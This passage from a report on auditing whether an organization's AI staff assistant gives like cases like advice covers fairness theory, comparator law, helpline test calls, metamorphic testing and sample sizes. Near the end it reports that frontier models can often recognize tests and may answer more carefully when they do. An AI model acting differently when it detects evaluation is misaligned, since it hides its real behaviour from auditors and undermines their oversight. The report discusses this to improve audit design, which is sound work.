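Disclosing a disability can change advice too. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 answers from six models to questions with two options. Some of the questions came from users who said they were autistic. The models disproportionately advised those users to avoid social events, confrontations, new experiences and romantic relationships. Only the advice about social events came from a scenario originally set at work, about whether to join coworkers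 for drinks after a draining day.

Wohn and colleagues interviewed eleven autistic people. Some found such advice supportive, while others found it infantilizing. A disclosed disability is plainly material when an employee asks about workplace accommodations, but it is less clear that it should change the advice about drinks. An organization will have to decide for each question whether a disclosed disability should change the answer.

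INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* describes a test in which a colleague in a responsible job shows signs of possible impairment. Eight models had to choose between handling the matter informally and reporting it. Mistral's standard mode never recommended a formal report, even when patients or air passengers might be at risk. Gemini moved sharply toward formal reporting as the danger increased.

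This article compares models rather than users of one model, so most of it does not apply to a single shared assistant, but its finding about settings does. When the researchers switched Mistral to a "thinking" mode in a high-risk aviation scenario, its advice changed from informal handling to immediate escalation. Copilot users can also choose between a quick response and longer reasoning, so two supervisors might get opposite advice about the same colleague. The article does not report how often the researchers repeated each scenario, so chance may explain some of these shifts.

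Telling the models about a formal duty to report made no material difference to their recommendations when the level of risk was held constant. Such a duty ought to change the advice, but an employee who is legally obliged to report could get the same answer as one who is not. An audit that looks only for different answers to similar cases would miss this fault. Retrieving the policy that contains the duty may not help if the model gives the duty little weight.

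Leave, discipline and accommodation seem to have no comparable controlled tests, although staff probably ask about them far more often.

### Questions that involve several company policies

The leave question at the imaginary company involves at least two rules, one on carrying leave over and one on probation. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how well chatbots handle requests that fall under more than one policy. In one example, a customer with diabetes asks about lunch options. One policy permits general product information and another prohibits personal medical advice, so the chatbot should give the nutrition facts without recommending what to eat.

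Liu and colleagues generated policies for 30 fictional companies, wrote 900 requests that each involved several rules, and tested nine models on them. The models got 33.1% of the requests wrong, with error rates from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. For five of the models, Liu and colleagues also split the requests into questions about one rule at a time, and the error rates fell to between 2.4% and 4.2%. When models failed, they usually made only one of two mistakes: withholding something they should have provided or providing something they should have withheld.

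The 33.1% figure depends heavily on how Liu and colleagues wrote the requests. In a separate comparison on two models, their full method produced a 31.9% error rate, compared with 4.0% for requests generated directly from the policy text. However, the judge model that marked the answers missed about 30% of the errors that people found in a sample, so the true error rates may be higher than reported.

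Their sample of real traffic is more informative. It contains 1,000 anonymized, hand-labeled exchanges from chatbots deployed at an organization they call Company M. The chatbots were wrong in 29.0% of the 476 exchanges that involved more than one policy, compared with 9.4% when a single policy applied and 2.2% when no policy clearly did.

These errors do not show how often users get conflicting advice. Two people making the same request involving several policies would get one right answer and one wrong answer 41% of the time if errors occurred independently, and never if errors always fell on the same requests. Liu and colleagues did not compare answers to similar requests, so their data cannot show which case is closer to the truth. The results do suggest checking questions that combine policies first, since they give the assistant more ways to go wrong.

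### What retrieval adds

In the controlled test, Liu and colleagues gave each model the company's complete set of policies. A staff assistant usually has to retrieve the relevant passages first, which can help or hurt. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that commercial legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries in an earlier evaluation, and general-purpose models on at least 58% in another study. Retrieval probably prevents many invented answers, but the two studies are not directly comparable, and neither rate measures how often two lawyers would get different advice.

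Kabra and colleagues found that Bloomberg's staff assistant sometimes cited a genuine document that did not contain the supporting text. They tested two models on about 500 queries from the pilot. With ordinary prompting, 73% of the larger model's answers cited at least one document that experts had chosen. The share rose to 93% when software checked the quoted passages against their sources before the model wrote its answer. More reliable sourcing should reduce conflicting advice, but the researchers did not compare the answers that different employees received.

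Retrieval also introduces variation that most of the legal and pay studies leave out, because their models had no company documents to search. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes retrieval systems as particularly prone to inconsistency when users paraphrase a question, and measures the consistency of the search and of the model's writing separately. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) notes that the documents may also contradict each other. An organization could therefore have a very stable model and still give two managers opposite advice about leave.

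### Documented conflicts in an official chatbot

New York's MyCity chatbot remains the clearest public case of an official assistant giving people conflicting compliance advice. Its developers said it drew on more than 2,000 city web pages, so it resembles a staff assistant with retrieval more closely than most models in controlled tests do.

The Markup's first investigation, which HackerNoon republished, includes an informal test with several users. The bot told one reporter that landlords had to accept housing vouchers. When ten other staff members asked the same question, it told all ten that landlords did not. Landlords did have to accept them, with rare exceptions. This is a real conflict between users, as is the disagreement Quartz later found on rental assistance. A small test can easily miss such a conflict. If a bot answers yes one time in ten, ten people who ask independently will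 all get no about 35% of the time.

Other well-known failures are evidence of bad advice, but that advice may have been the same for everyone. The bot told The Markup that businesses could refuse cash, which city law prohibits, but there is no record of it giving anyone the correct answer. Liu and colleagues put 30 difficult requests to each of three other municipal chatbots, in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the 90 responses wrong. They did not test whether another resident would have received a different response.

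Even in the voucher case, the cause of the inconsistent answers is unclear, since the city may have changed the bot between questions. The cause matters little to employees, because two people can be treated just as unequally when advice changes from week to week as when it varies at random. There seems to be no comparable public case involving an internal staff assistant.

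## Deciding which cases are alike and which differences matter

No two cases are identical, so an organization that looks for conflicting answers has to decide which differences ought to change the advice.

### The principle and Westen's objection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea that like cases deserve like treatment to Plato and Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that quarrels arise when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. He also saw that people who accept the principle can disagree about what it requires. All agree that shares should follow merit, but supporters of democracy identify merit with free status, supporters of oligarchy with wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy with excellence.

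According to *Hart on the role of justice in the concept of law* (2022), the 20th-century legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the principle of treating like cases alike and different cases differently from the criteria that determine which likenesses count. Those criteria come from the law. For a question about leave, the principle is the same at every company, but the criteria depend on local law and the company's own policy.

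The legal scholar Peter Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, argued that the principle of treating like cases alike has no content of its own. Burton (1982), in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, sets out the argument. No two people are alike in every respect, so if "alike" meant that, the principle would apply to nobody. If it meant alike in at least one respect, the principle would require the same treatment for everybody, since any two people have something in common. "Alike" must therefore mean alike in the respects that some moral or legal rule makes relevant. But anyone who has that rule can apply it to each person separately, so comparing people adds nothing.

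Westen has a point about the leave question. If the policy lets employees on probation carry over five days with approval, the logistics manager got a wrong answer. An auditor could establish that by checking the answer against the policy, without seeing the sales manager's conversation.

Burton replies that rules depend on comparisons too. Someone has to choose the rule, interpret it, describe the facts, interpret that description and decide whether the rule and the description match. The rule's wording does not settle these choices. For example, an employee may have passed a probation review but not yet received the confirmation letter. To decide whether the employee is still on probation, the personnel office will probably look at how it handled similar employees before.

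Peters (1997) agrees with Westen that the traditional principle of equality is a tautology, but identifies a non-tautological version in which one person's treatment is itself a reason to treat an equal the same way. This version matters most when a policy leaves the decision to the manager. No rule then entitles either employee to carry leave over, so the only way to see that one of them was treated worse is to compare the two.

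Whoever is right about the philosophy, Westen's argument means in practice that the organization must write down the material facts for each kind of question before it compares answers. Otherwise, anyone who wants to defend two different answers can look for some difference between the cases and call it material.

### A formal version

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, expressed the principle as an inequality, which computer scientists call individual fairness:

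D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

They had decisions about people in mind, such as university admissions, but the inequality also fits advice:

- x and y are two cases, such as the two employees on probation.
- M is the procedure that produces the outcome, here the assistant. Mx is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible answer in case x, and My is the same for case y.
- D is the distance between those two sets of probabilities.
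- d is the distance between the cases themselves, for the purpose of this particular question. It is zero if they are alike.

Under this rule, the assistant's answers may differ no more than the cases do. Suppose it would answer yes to the sales manager 90% of the time and to the logistics manager 60% of the time. D is often the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the differences in each answer's probability. The probabilities of yes and no each differ by 0.3, so D is 0.3. If the cases agree on every material fact, d is 0 and the assistant breaks the rule. If one employee works under a different country's law and the organization sets d at 1, the rule imposes no limit, because the statistical distance cannot exceed 1.

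The inequality compares probabilities rather than actual answers, so it doesn't detect conflicts that arise by chance. An assistant that gave each user a yes half the time, at random, would satisfy it, yet two managers would get opposite answers half the time. An auditor could use the inequality to learn whether department or tone changes the odds, but not how often colleagues receive conflicting advice.

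The rule also doesn't require different answers to different cases. As Dwork and colleagues point out, a procedure can satisfy it by treating everyone identically, so they pair it with a measure of how useful the outcomes are. Aristotle's principle was more demanding. In the passage that Lee reproduces in *Aristotle on Distributive Justice*, just shares are in proportion to the people who receive them, so unequal people should get unequal shares. An audit should therefore include pairs of cases that ought to get different answers, such as one supervisor who has a legal duty to report a colleague and another who doesn't.

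Choosing d is harder than estimating D, which an auditor can do by asking the same questions many times. The answers can't show how different two cases should be considered. Dwork and colleagues describe justifying this distance as one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Ideally, d would reflect the truth about who is similar, but they expect that in practice it will be society's best approximation of that truth. They want it to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it.

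Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises the question of where the distance measure should come from, and mentions a proposal to bring in a human arbiter. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that cases similar in one context may not be similar in another. A company therefore needs separate lists of the differences that matter for leave and for expenses, and a hospital needs them for dosing and for discharge.

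For most questions, an organization doesn't need a numerical scale. It can set d to 0 when two cases agree on every material fact and to 1 otherwise, which amounts to the definition of like cases. This is crude, because employees who started a day apart would count as entirely different if the list of material facts included the exact start date. The list should therefore use the policy's categories, such as "on probation", and leave out finer detail.

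Dwork and colleagues also warn that ignoring a characteristic such as sex does not prevent discrimination, because other information can reveal it. A fact on a list of material facts can reveal it too. If a company lists working hours as material and most of its part-time staff are women, the list could excuse worse advice about women. The company should be able to explain why each fact changes the answer.

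### How employment law chooses comparators

For decades, courts have had to decide which employees are alike. In the United States, a common way to show discrimination is to point to a comparator, a "similarly situated" colleague outside the employee's protected group whom the employer treated better. In *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit tried to settle how similar the two must be. It held that comparators must be "similarly situated in all material respects". It rejected "nearly identical" as too strict, along with a proposal to accept any comparison that was not effectively useless.

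The court said that a comparator will ordinarily have engaged in the same basic conduct, been subject to the same policy, had the same supervisor and shared the employee's work or disciplinary history. Job titles need not match, and minor differences in duties do not rule out a comparison. In Britain, section 23 of the Equality Act 2010 likewise requires that there be "no material difference" between the cases. Under the same section, if a claim is about sexual orientation, it is not a material difference that one person is married and the other is in a civil partnership. An organization can do the same by listing facts that must never change an answer alongside those that should.

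The facts of *Lewis* show how much depends on the choice. Jacqueline Lewis, an African-American detective, had suffered a heart attack. After her doctor advised against the Taser shock that the police department required in training, the city put her on unpaid leave. It dismissed her after 21 days, when her paid leave had run out and she had not completed the paperwork for more. The city gave two white male officers who failed fitness tests 90 days to pass, and it kept one of them on leave for 449 days before dismissing him.

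The majority held that the men were not valid comparators. The city had placed them on leave years later, under a different policy, and for problems that they could in theory fix, whereas Lewis's condition was chronic. Three judges disagreed because the city had judged all three officers physically unfit for duty. They warned that a court can almost always find some difference if it looks hard enough. Both sides accepted the same test but disagreed about which facts were material. Writing the list in advance reveals such disagreements before anyone knows whose answer is at stake, though it does not remove them.

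Uneven treatment can become evidence of discrimination by shifting the burden of explanation to the employer. An employee who identifies a valid comparator and meets the other requirements creates a presumption of discrimination. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the difference, and loses if it gives none. If it gives one, the employee must show that the reason was a pretext.

Suppose the logistics employee belongs to a protected group and the sales employee does not. If losing the leave is serious enough to support a discrimination claim, the logistics employee could use the two decisions as evidence. The employer might reply that an assistant gave its managers different advice by chance. Chance is not a discriminatory motive, but the employer would need records to make the explanation credible. The employer might also argue that different supervisors made the decisions,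 which usually weakens a comparison. It is unclear how a court would apply that argument to supervisors who followed the same assistant.

### A table of facts for the leave question

A simple test for each fact is to change it alone and ask whether the policy, the law or accepted professional guidance would then require different advice. The table applies this test to the sales and logistics managers' questions. It also includes a finance manager's question about an employee in another country, where the law in this example lets everyone carry over ten days without approval.

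| Fact | Sales | Logistics | Finance | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's country | Country A | Country A | Country B | Yes |
| Contract type | Permanent | Permanent | Permanent | Yes |
| Date of the policy that applies | This January | This January | This January | Yes |
| Probation status | On probation | On probation | On probation | Yes |
| User's role | Sales manager | Logistics manager | Finance manager | No |
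| Tone of the question | Brisk | Apologetic | Formal | No |
| Assistant's answer | Yes, up to five days, with approval | No, unused leave lapses | Yes, up to ten days, no approval needed | – |

The sales and logistics cases agree on all four material facts, so their different answers are inconsistent. The sales and finance answers also differ, but the employee's country justifies the difference.

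A difference in a material fact justifies different answers only if it explains how the answers differ. If Country B had no law on carrying leave over and the company applied one policy everywhere, the finance manager should have received the same answer as the sales manager. The personnel office should therefore record what each fact on the list changes, such as the number of days or the need for approval.

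Cases should be compared by the policy version that governs each employee's leave, regardless of which version the assistant retrieved. If the company changes its policy on January 1, managers asking about leave under the old and new rules should get different answers. But if the current policy governed both cases and the assistant answered the logistics manager from last year's handbook, the conflict can't be justified by policy date.

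The user's role does not change what the employee is entitled to, but it can change the next step. A manager needs to know how to approve the request, while an employee needs to know whom to ask. The company could list role as a difference that matters for the procedure but not for the number of days.

The personnel office is best placed to write this list, with help from the lawyers, while clinicians should write the lists for medical questions. As Burton's argument implies, no list will anticipate every case. When the list does not settle whether two cases are alike, reviewers can decide, record the reason and apply the same decision next time.

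### The case for tailored advice

One objection is that good advisers adapt to the person they are advising, and that giving everyone the same advice could even be dangerous. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put health and finance questions that anyone might ask to three models. They then had another model rate the safety of each answer twice, first assuming a generic user and then using a profile of a particular person. For highly vulnerable people, the typical score for the same answers dropped from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

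*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) found the same effect in real use. The study identified 15,555 health conversations in the chat histories of 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A judge model scored the answers first in isolation, then with a profile of the user compiled from earlier conversations. About one in four conversations rated safe in isolation were rated unsafe with the profile. Fitness advice went from one of the safest kinds to one of the riskiest once the judge model had the users' medical conditions. The scores come from a language model rather than clinicians, and measure risk rather than actual harm. Even so, the basic point is hard to dispute, since heavy lifting is reasonable advice for a healthy adult but bad advice for someone recovering from surgery.

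This evidence supports improving the list of material facts more than it supports giving different answers to like cases. The relevant details, such as an ulcer or a recent operation, are facts about the case because the person asking is usually the person the advice concerns. In the leave example, the advice concerns the employee, and the manager's age, expertise and writing style don't affect that employee's rights.

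An assistant can still adapt how it explains the answer. It might define "probation" for a new manager and cite the clause for a lawyer. But the entitlement should stay the same, so it should tell both that the limit is five days and that manager approval is required. The "factual floor" in the test on quitting smoking applied the same idea. The line between explanation and substance is less clear in medicine, where simplifying an explanation can easily remove a warning the patient needs.

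In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) offer a useful model for deciding which personal details belong on a list of material facts. For each of 30 requests for advice, they typically identified two or three "decision-flip" facts, which could change what advice is safe, and three to five others that would only make the answer more personal. For someone training for a marathon, a heart condition is a decision-flip fact, while the time available for training is not. This suggests that the list can be short, although they worked with invented people and everyday decisions rather than company policy.

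Litvak and Liu's experiments also show a danger in letting the assistant infer personal facts. When they gave five models a short memory of the user, 3.7% to 11.7% of answers, depending on the model, contained a personal detail that the model had invented or got wrong. Without the memory, at most 1% did. An invented detail does not warrant a different answer, so auditors should count a material fact only if the user stated it or a reliable record contains it.

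Often nobody has stated a fact that matters to the advice. Kempermann and colleagues added as many as five personal details to each question, choosing either those that users said they would mention or those that professionals considered most relevant. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the two safety ratings. A list of material facts therefore needs a "not stated" value for each one. When a material fact is missing, a good assistant asks for it or gives advice for each possibility. Litvak and Liu found that models asked more clarifying questions when their instructions listed categories of personal information and marked the missing ones as unknown.

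If two managers get conflicting advice about the same employee because only one of them mentioned probation, the auditor should record the fault as the assistant's failure to ask about it.

### Grades of conflict

Answers to cases that count as alike can still differ, and the differences range from harmless to serious. Reviewers and any software that compares logged answers need agreed categories for these differences, and the table defines four.

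| Grade | How the answers differ | Example | Is it a material conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite action | One permits or recommends what the other rules out | Carry the leave over; the leave lapses | Yes |
| Different threshold or deadline | They agree on the action but give different numbers, dates or limits | Five days; ten days | Yes, if a case could fall between the two |
| Missing warning | One leaves out a condition, risk or exception | Only one mentions the manager's approval | Yes, if the warning would change what someone does |
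| Different emphasis | They contain the same advice and warnings but differ in order, length or tone | One starts with the limit, the other with how to apply | Rarely, in a single pair |

When two answers give different thresholds, the difference affects only some people. If one answer gives a limit of five unused days and another gives ten, an employee with three unused days is unaffected, but an employee with eight could lose some. The organization should still correct the discrepancy, because the next employee to ask may have eight.

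The grade describes how two answers differ, not how much harm they could cause. Opposite answers about a parking permit matter less than a missing warning about a dangerous drug interaction. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella list unsafe dosage guidance, missing safety warnings and failure to refer users to a professional among the common failures in their health conversations. If two clinicians received different doses for similar patients, the conflict would fall in the second grade, but a wrong dose could be fatal. Reviewers should therefore record the possible consequences separately. They could use the three questions in Kempermann and colleagues' rating method: how likely harm is, how severe it would be, and whether the answer contains adequate safeguards.

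Differences in emphasis that seem minor in any one pair of answers can form a pattern across many pairs. Born and colleagues, for example, found that models mentioned childcare support mostly to women. An organization that discards every difference in emphasis would miss such a pattern, so it should count these differences even if nobody reviews the individual pairs.

### Questions on which experts disagree

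Some questions have no agreed answer, and an assistant that picks a side may pick a different one for the next user. In a June 2026 employment case, for example, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled against a Texas schoolteacher who said he had lost his job because of his Mexican American ancestry (HR Dive, 2026). His claim failed because he could not identify a comparator, meaning a similarly situated colleague whom his employer had treated better. The Fifth Circuit contrasted its approach with a 2023 decision in which the Eleventh Circuit had let a claim proceed without a comparator.

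Suppose two managers at one company ask whether an employee needs a comparator to sue for discrimination. If one works in Texas, in the Fifth Circuit, and the other in Georgia, in the Eleventh, they should get different answers because of where they work. A lawyer writing guidance for every US office needs to know both circuits' rules. If the assistant gives this lawyer only the Fifth Circuit's rule and gives a colleague with the same task only the Eleventh's, its answers conflict, even though each accurately describes the law in one circuit.

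When location and other material facts do not resolve a disagreement, the consistent answer may be to report the disagreement. Every user with a like case should then learn the main positions, who holds them and what might decide between them. Auditors can check this as they would any other advice. If one doctor learns that specialists disagree about a transfusion and another receives only a flat recommendation, the second doctor has not been warned about the disagreement.

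Reporting a disagreement can also become a way to avoid answering. If the leave policy is clear, a manager who hears that "views differ" has received bad advice. An organization cannot infer that experts disagree just because its assistant keeps changing its answer, since Chandak and colleagues found no link between the two. The specialists responsible for each subject should decide which questions are open.

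The organization can end disagreements on matters within its own discretion. If personnel officers differ on whether managers should normally approve carry-over during probation, the company can adopt a default and add it to the documents the assistant searches. It can't do this for a disputed point of law, or for a medical choice that depends on what the patient values. In the medical case, the patient's preference is a material fact, so the assistant should ask about it.

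## Testing the assistant with planted questions

Planted questions are test cases that an auditor puts to the assistant through one or several accounts. They make a good first test because the auditor invents the manager and the employee, and so needs no access to staff conversations. The work can begin before the organization has decided who may read its logs.

### Test calls to helplines

Auditors have tested human advisers this way for at least two decades. In July 2004, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, made 420 calls to the helpline for Medicare, the public health insurance program for older and disabled people. According to GAO's *Medicare* (2004), the auditors drafted 20 questions on the most common topics, and the agency that runs Medicare confirmed the right answers. GAO then chose six of the questions without telling the agency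 which, and asked each one 70 times. Callers used fictional names and phoned at random times that matched the helpline's usual traffic. The representatives did not know the calls were tests.

Representatives answered accurately in 61% of the calls and inaccurately in 29%. Callers got no answer in the other 10%. Accuracy varied widely by question. Representatives were right 81% of the time about whether someone with a supplementary policy could get a drug discount card. When callers asked whether a woman with three stated sources of income qualified for a $600 credit, 14 got the right answer and 55 got the wrong one. Some of her income did not count toward the limit, but representatives had to open a second script to learn that, and most apparently did not. An assistant can fail in the same way if its search returns a general policy page and misses the exception.

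Routine quality checks had suggested much higher accuracy. In April 2004, consultants made 49 test calls about the discount card and a planned drug benefit, and found accuracy of 39% to 69%. That month, reviewers who listened to ordinary calls on all topics rated about 94% of them accurate. The mix of topics may explain part of the gap, and the reviewers could pass an answer that was correct but incomplete. They also did not track accuracy by question, so they could not have noticed that callers with one question were usually misinformed. In a later round of 500 test calls to the helpline, GAO found that about two-thirds of the answers were accurate and complete, and that accuracy again varied widely between questions.

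In a third test, auditors looked for contradictions among colleagues. For GAO's *Medicare Part D* (2006), they called ten companies that sold Medicare drug plans and asked each company's call center five questions, 18 times each. Representatives gave an accurate and complete answer in 34% of the 864 calls that reached one. At three call centers, some representatives said that company policy forbade them to name the cheapest plan, while their colleagues named one. At all ten, when callers asked whether a low-income relative could join a plan without paying a premium, some representatives answered correctly, some answered incorrectly and some said they didn't know.

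The Medicare agency objected that these were not the questions callers usually ask. GAO replied that it had taken its topics partly from the agency's list of frequent questions, and that a senior official had agreed that representatives should be able to answer them. An organization can avoid much of this argument by having its personnel office approve the questions and acceptable answers in advance. The team that maintains the assistant should not see them, because it might correct only the assistant's answers to those questions.

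### Writing the cases

The first cases should cover subjects where bad advice would do the most harm, such as dismissal, conflicts of interest or drug doses. Within those subjects, the auditor needs topics that staff ask about, and can find these without reading anyone's conversations. The help desk can count its tickets by category, the intranet team can list the most visited policy pages, and personnel officers know what people phone about. The auditor should write extra cases for questions that combine two policies, since Liu and colleagues found many more errors there.

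Personnel officers should then write new cases about invented people rather than change the names in real messages, because an unusual combination of facts can still identify an employee. To get natural wording, the auditor can give several volunteers a card with the facts and ask each to type the question as they normally would.

Each case needs a fixed value for every material fact on the organization's list. A specialist should also confirm that the features the auditor plans to vary should not affect the advice. For example, Kearney and colleagues had a doctor check that the advice about each symptom in their medical questions should not depend on the user's demographics.

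The assistant may ask for more information before it answers. GAO's callers in 2006 had details such as drug doses ready in case a representative asked. An auditor can likewise prepare replies, so that the assistant gets the same facts in every run.

### Running and scoring the test

The auditor now tests every combination of wording, identity cues, account permissions and day, several times each. Suppose the leave question has four wordings, three descriptions of the user, two accounts with different permissions and two test days. That makes 48 combinations, or 240 runs with five repeats of each. Every run contributes to every comparison, so the auditor can compare 120 answers from the sales account with 120 from the logistics account, and 60 answers for each wording. Changing one thing at a time from a standard version would spread the same 240 runs over eight versions, with only 30 answers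 for each. It would also miss faults that occur only when two conditions are combined, such as an old wiki page that turns up only when the logistics account uses a particular phrase.

Test runs should go through the same application that staff use. Yousefi and colleagues sent their questions about smoking directly to the models through the providers' APIs. That works for comparing models, but in a company it would bypass the document search and user permissions, which may be causing the conflicting advice.

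Each run should start a new conversation, with memory off or in a known state. Otherwise the assistant may draw on an earlier answer, and the repeated answers will agree more than answers given to two different users would. The auditor should alternate between the two accounts so that a document update during testing affects both equally. The auditor should also keep a list of the test conversations so that nobody later mistakes them for real ones.

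Reviewers then record what each answer recommends, with its numbers and conditions, and grade the differences without knowing which account or wording produced them. They should count refusals separately, because a manager whom the assistant refers to the personnel office has to wait for an answer but has not received the opposite advice. Where a written policy settles the question, reviewers should also check whether the answers are correct. In GAO's test, most answers about the $600 credit were wrong, so reviewers can't assume that the more frequent answer is right.

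### Paired testing

In a paired test, two inputs differ only in one detail that should not affect the answer. For example, one version of the leave question begins "I manage the sales team" and the other begins "I manage the logistics team". If the answers differ consistently, that detail is the cause.

Yousefi and colleagues could not separate the effect of expertise from the effects of occupation and smoking history, so they recommend a follow-up that varies one attribute at a time.

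Some identity cues are hard to isolate in this way. Kearney and colleagues used real conversations because, they argue, tests that change only a name or another stated attribute miss what a person's writing reveals. An organization can imitate this by inventing conversations in different styles. This makes the test somewhat less precise, because changing the style can easily change the meaning, so a personnel officer has to check that the material facts are unchanged.

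### Metamorphic testing

Paired testing of this kind is a special case of metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when they have no list of correct outputs. The auditor makes a known change to the input, which should either leave the answer unchanged or alter it in a known way. The method checks relations among several runs instead of comparing each one with a correct answer, as the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define such a relation as an implication. For two inputs, it is:

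Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here x₁ and x₂ are inputs to the system f, and f(x₁) and f(x₂) are its outputs. Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs, such as "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁", and Rₒ is the relation that should then hold between the outputs, such as "they give the same advice". If Rᵢ holds and Rₒ doesn't, the test has found a fault.

The table applies this to an employee on probation in Country A who has three days of unused leave and a manager willing to approve the request.

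| Change to the input | What should happen to the answer |
|---|---|
| Reword the question | Nothing |
| Say that the user manages logistics instead of sales | Nothing |
| Add that the user is busy with the annual budget | Nothing |
| Move the employee to Country B | The limit changes from five days with approval to ten days without |
| Raise the unused leave from three days to eight | The answer changes from "all three carry over" to "five carry over and three lapse" |
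| Ask whether the leave lapses instead of whether it carries over | Yes becomes no |

An assistant that told everyone the same thing would pass the first three rows and fail the last three.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research. Most require the outputs to be equivalent, and the next most common kind requires them to differ. They tested three models on 36 of the relations, in about 560,000 tests, and the models violated them 18% of the time on average. The tasks were language exercises, such as judging whether a review is positive, and the models are now old, so the rate is weak evidence about advice from a current assistant.

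Their experience with false alarms is more relevant. They checked 937 of the reported violations by hand and found that many were not faults. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) lists paraphrases and synonyms among the usual changes, and either can alter the meaning slightly. "Carry over" and "cash in" might pass for synonyms, but a personnel officer would know that they concern different entitlements. People should therefore approve each rewording before the test and read the conflicting answers afterward.

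### How many times to ask

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, yes and no, and that the assistant gives the less frequent one with probability p. Two users disagree if the first gets the minority answer and the second the majority answer, which has probability p(1 − p), or the other way around, which has the same probability. Altogether:

Probability that two users disagree = 2p(1 − p)

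An auditor who asks n times fails to see the conflict only if all n answers are the same. They are all the minority answer with probability pⁿ and all the majority answer with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Hence:

Probability that n runs reveal both answers = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2, two users get conflicting answers 32% of the time. Asking the question five times reveals the conflict with probability 1 − 0.00032 − 0.32768, or 67%, and asking it 20 times raises the probability to 99%. The table gives other values.

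| Minority answer (p) | Two users disagree | Found in 5 runs | Found in 20 runs | Found in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 18% | 41% | 88% | 99% |
| 20% | 32% | 67% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

GAO's question about the $600 credit is close to the worked example. The right answer was in the minority, given in 14 of 69 calls, so p was about 0.2. If every wrong answer was "no", two callers would have received opposite answers about 32% of the time.

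Five repeats are enough to find questions on which the assistant is badly divided, but even 20 identical answers do not rule out a serious problem. At p = 0.14, all 20 runs agree about 5% of the time, although two users would get different answers 24% of the time. An auditor with a limited budget could ask every question five times, then use the remaining runs on high-stakes questions whose answers have all agreed so far. Once both answers have appeared, more runs only refine the estimate of p.

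The formulas assume that runs are independent and that p is the same for everyone. If the sales account gets a yes with probability a and the logistics account with probability b, a sales manager and a logistics manager will get different answers with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, that is 42%. Two sales managers would get different answers 18% of the time, and two logistics managers 48%.

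Detecting a gap between two accounts takes more runs than detecting a conflict. With five runs per account, five yeses against three could easily be chance. The auditor needs roughly 32 runs per account for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between yes rates of 90% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level.

### What planted questions miss

Planted questions cover only what the auditor thought to ask, and accuracy can vary widely by topic. For the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors made 167 test calls to the tax agency. Its staff answered accurately 17% of the time on individual taxes, 56% on benefits and 54% on business taxes. The auditors also put six questions to the agency's chatbot, which got two right, while other public AI tools got five right.

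The Canada Revenue Agency's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) replies that the 17% came from 50 calls with general questions. About 80% of real calls concern the caller's own account, and the agency found 92% accuracy overall in its reviews of more than 100,000 recordings. The auditors' sample of recordings partly supports this. Staff were accurate on 93% of questions about individuals' own tax accounts and on 50% of general questions about individual taxes. The 50% figure probably rests on only about ten calls, so it is uncertain how far the test calls understated accuracy even on general questions. But the 17% does not describe the helpline as a whole, and the auditors did not say it did.

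A test account can also miss inconsistent advice. It can belong to the same permission groups as a sales manager's account and open the same shared folders, but it has no inbox, past meetings or memory built up over months of use. If last year's leave rules remain only in an email to the sales team, the assistant will never retrieve them for the test account. Volunteers can partly make up for this by asking the planted question from their own accounts and passing on the answer, after checking that it does not quote anything private.

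Planted questions also tend to be tidier than real ones. The auditor states every material fact in one message, whereas a manager may forget to mention probation or bring it up three messages later. Some versions should therefore leave out a fact to see whether the assistant always asks for it or sometimes guesses.

The model may also recognize that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often do this. If the assistant answers more carefully when it detects a test, the audit will understate the number of conflicts. It is hard to establish how often a particular assistant detects tests, because a prompt that brings out this ability in one model can work little better than chance on another. An ordinary question about leave is probably harder to recognize as a test than a staged emergency, especially if the auditor keeps the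 volunteers' typing errors and spreads the runs over several days.

Recordings of real calls avoid these problems, but each recording contains only one caller's answer. For *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors for the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) listened to 200 recorded calls to the tax service and found 14 instances of inaccurate information. To learn whether another caller with the same problem was told something different, the auditors would have had to find a second call about a similar case.

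## Which records an audit needs and what the law allows

An organization with a shared assistant may have records of both the sales manager's and the logistics manager's conversations, depending on what the product saves and for how long. The law limits who may read these records and why.

### What to log

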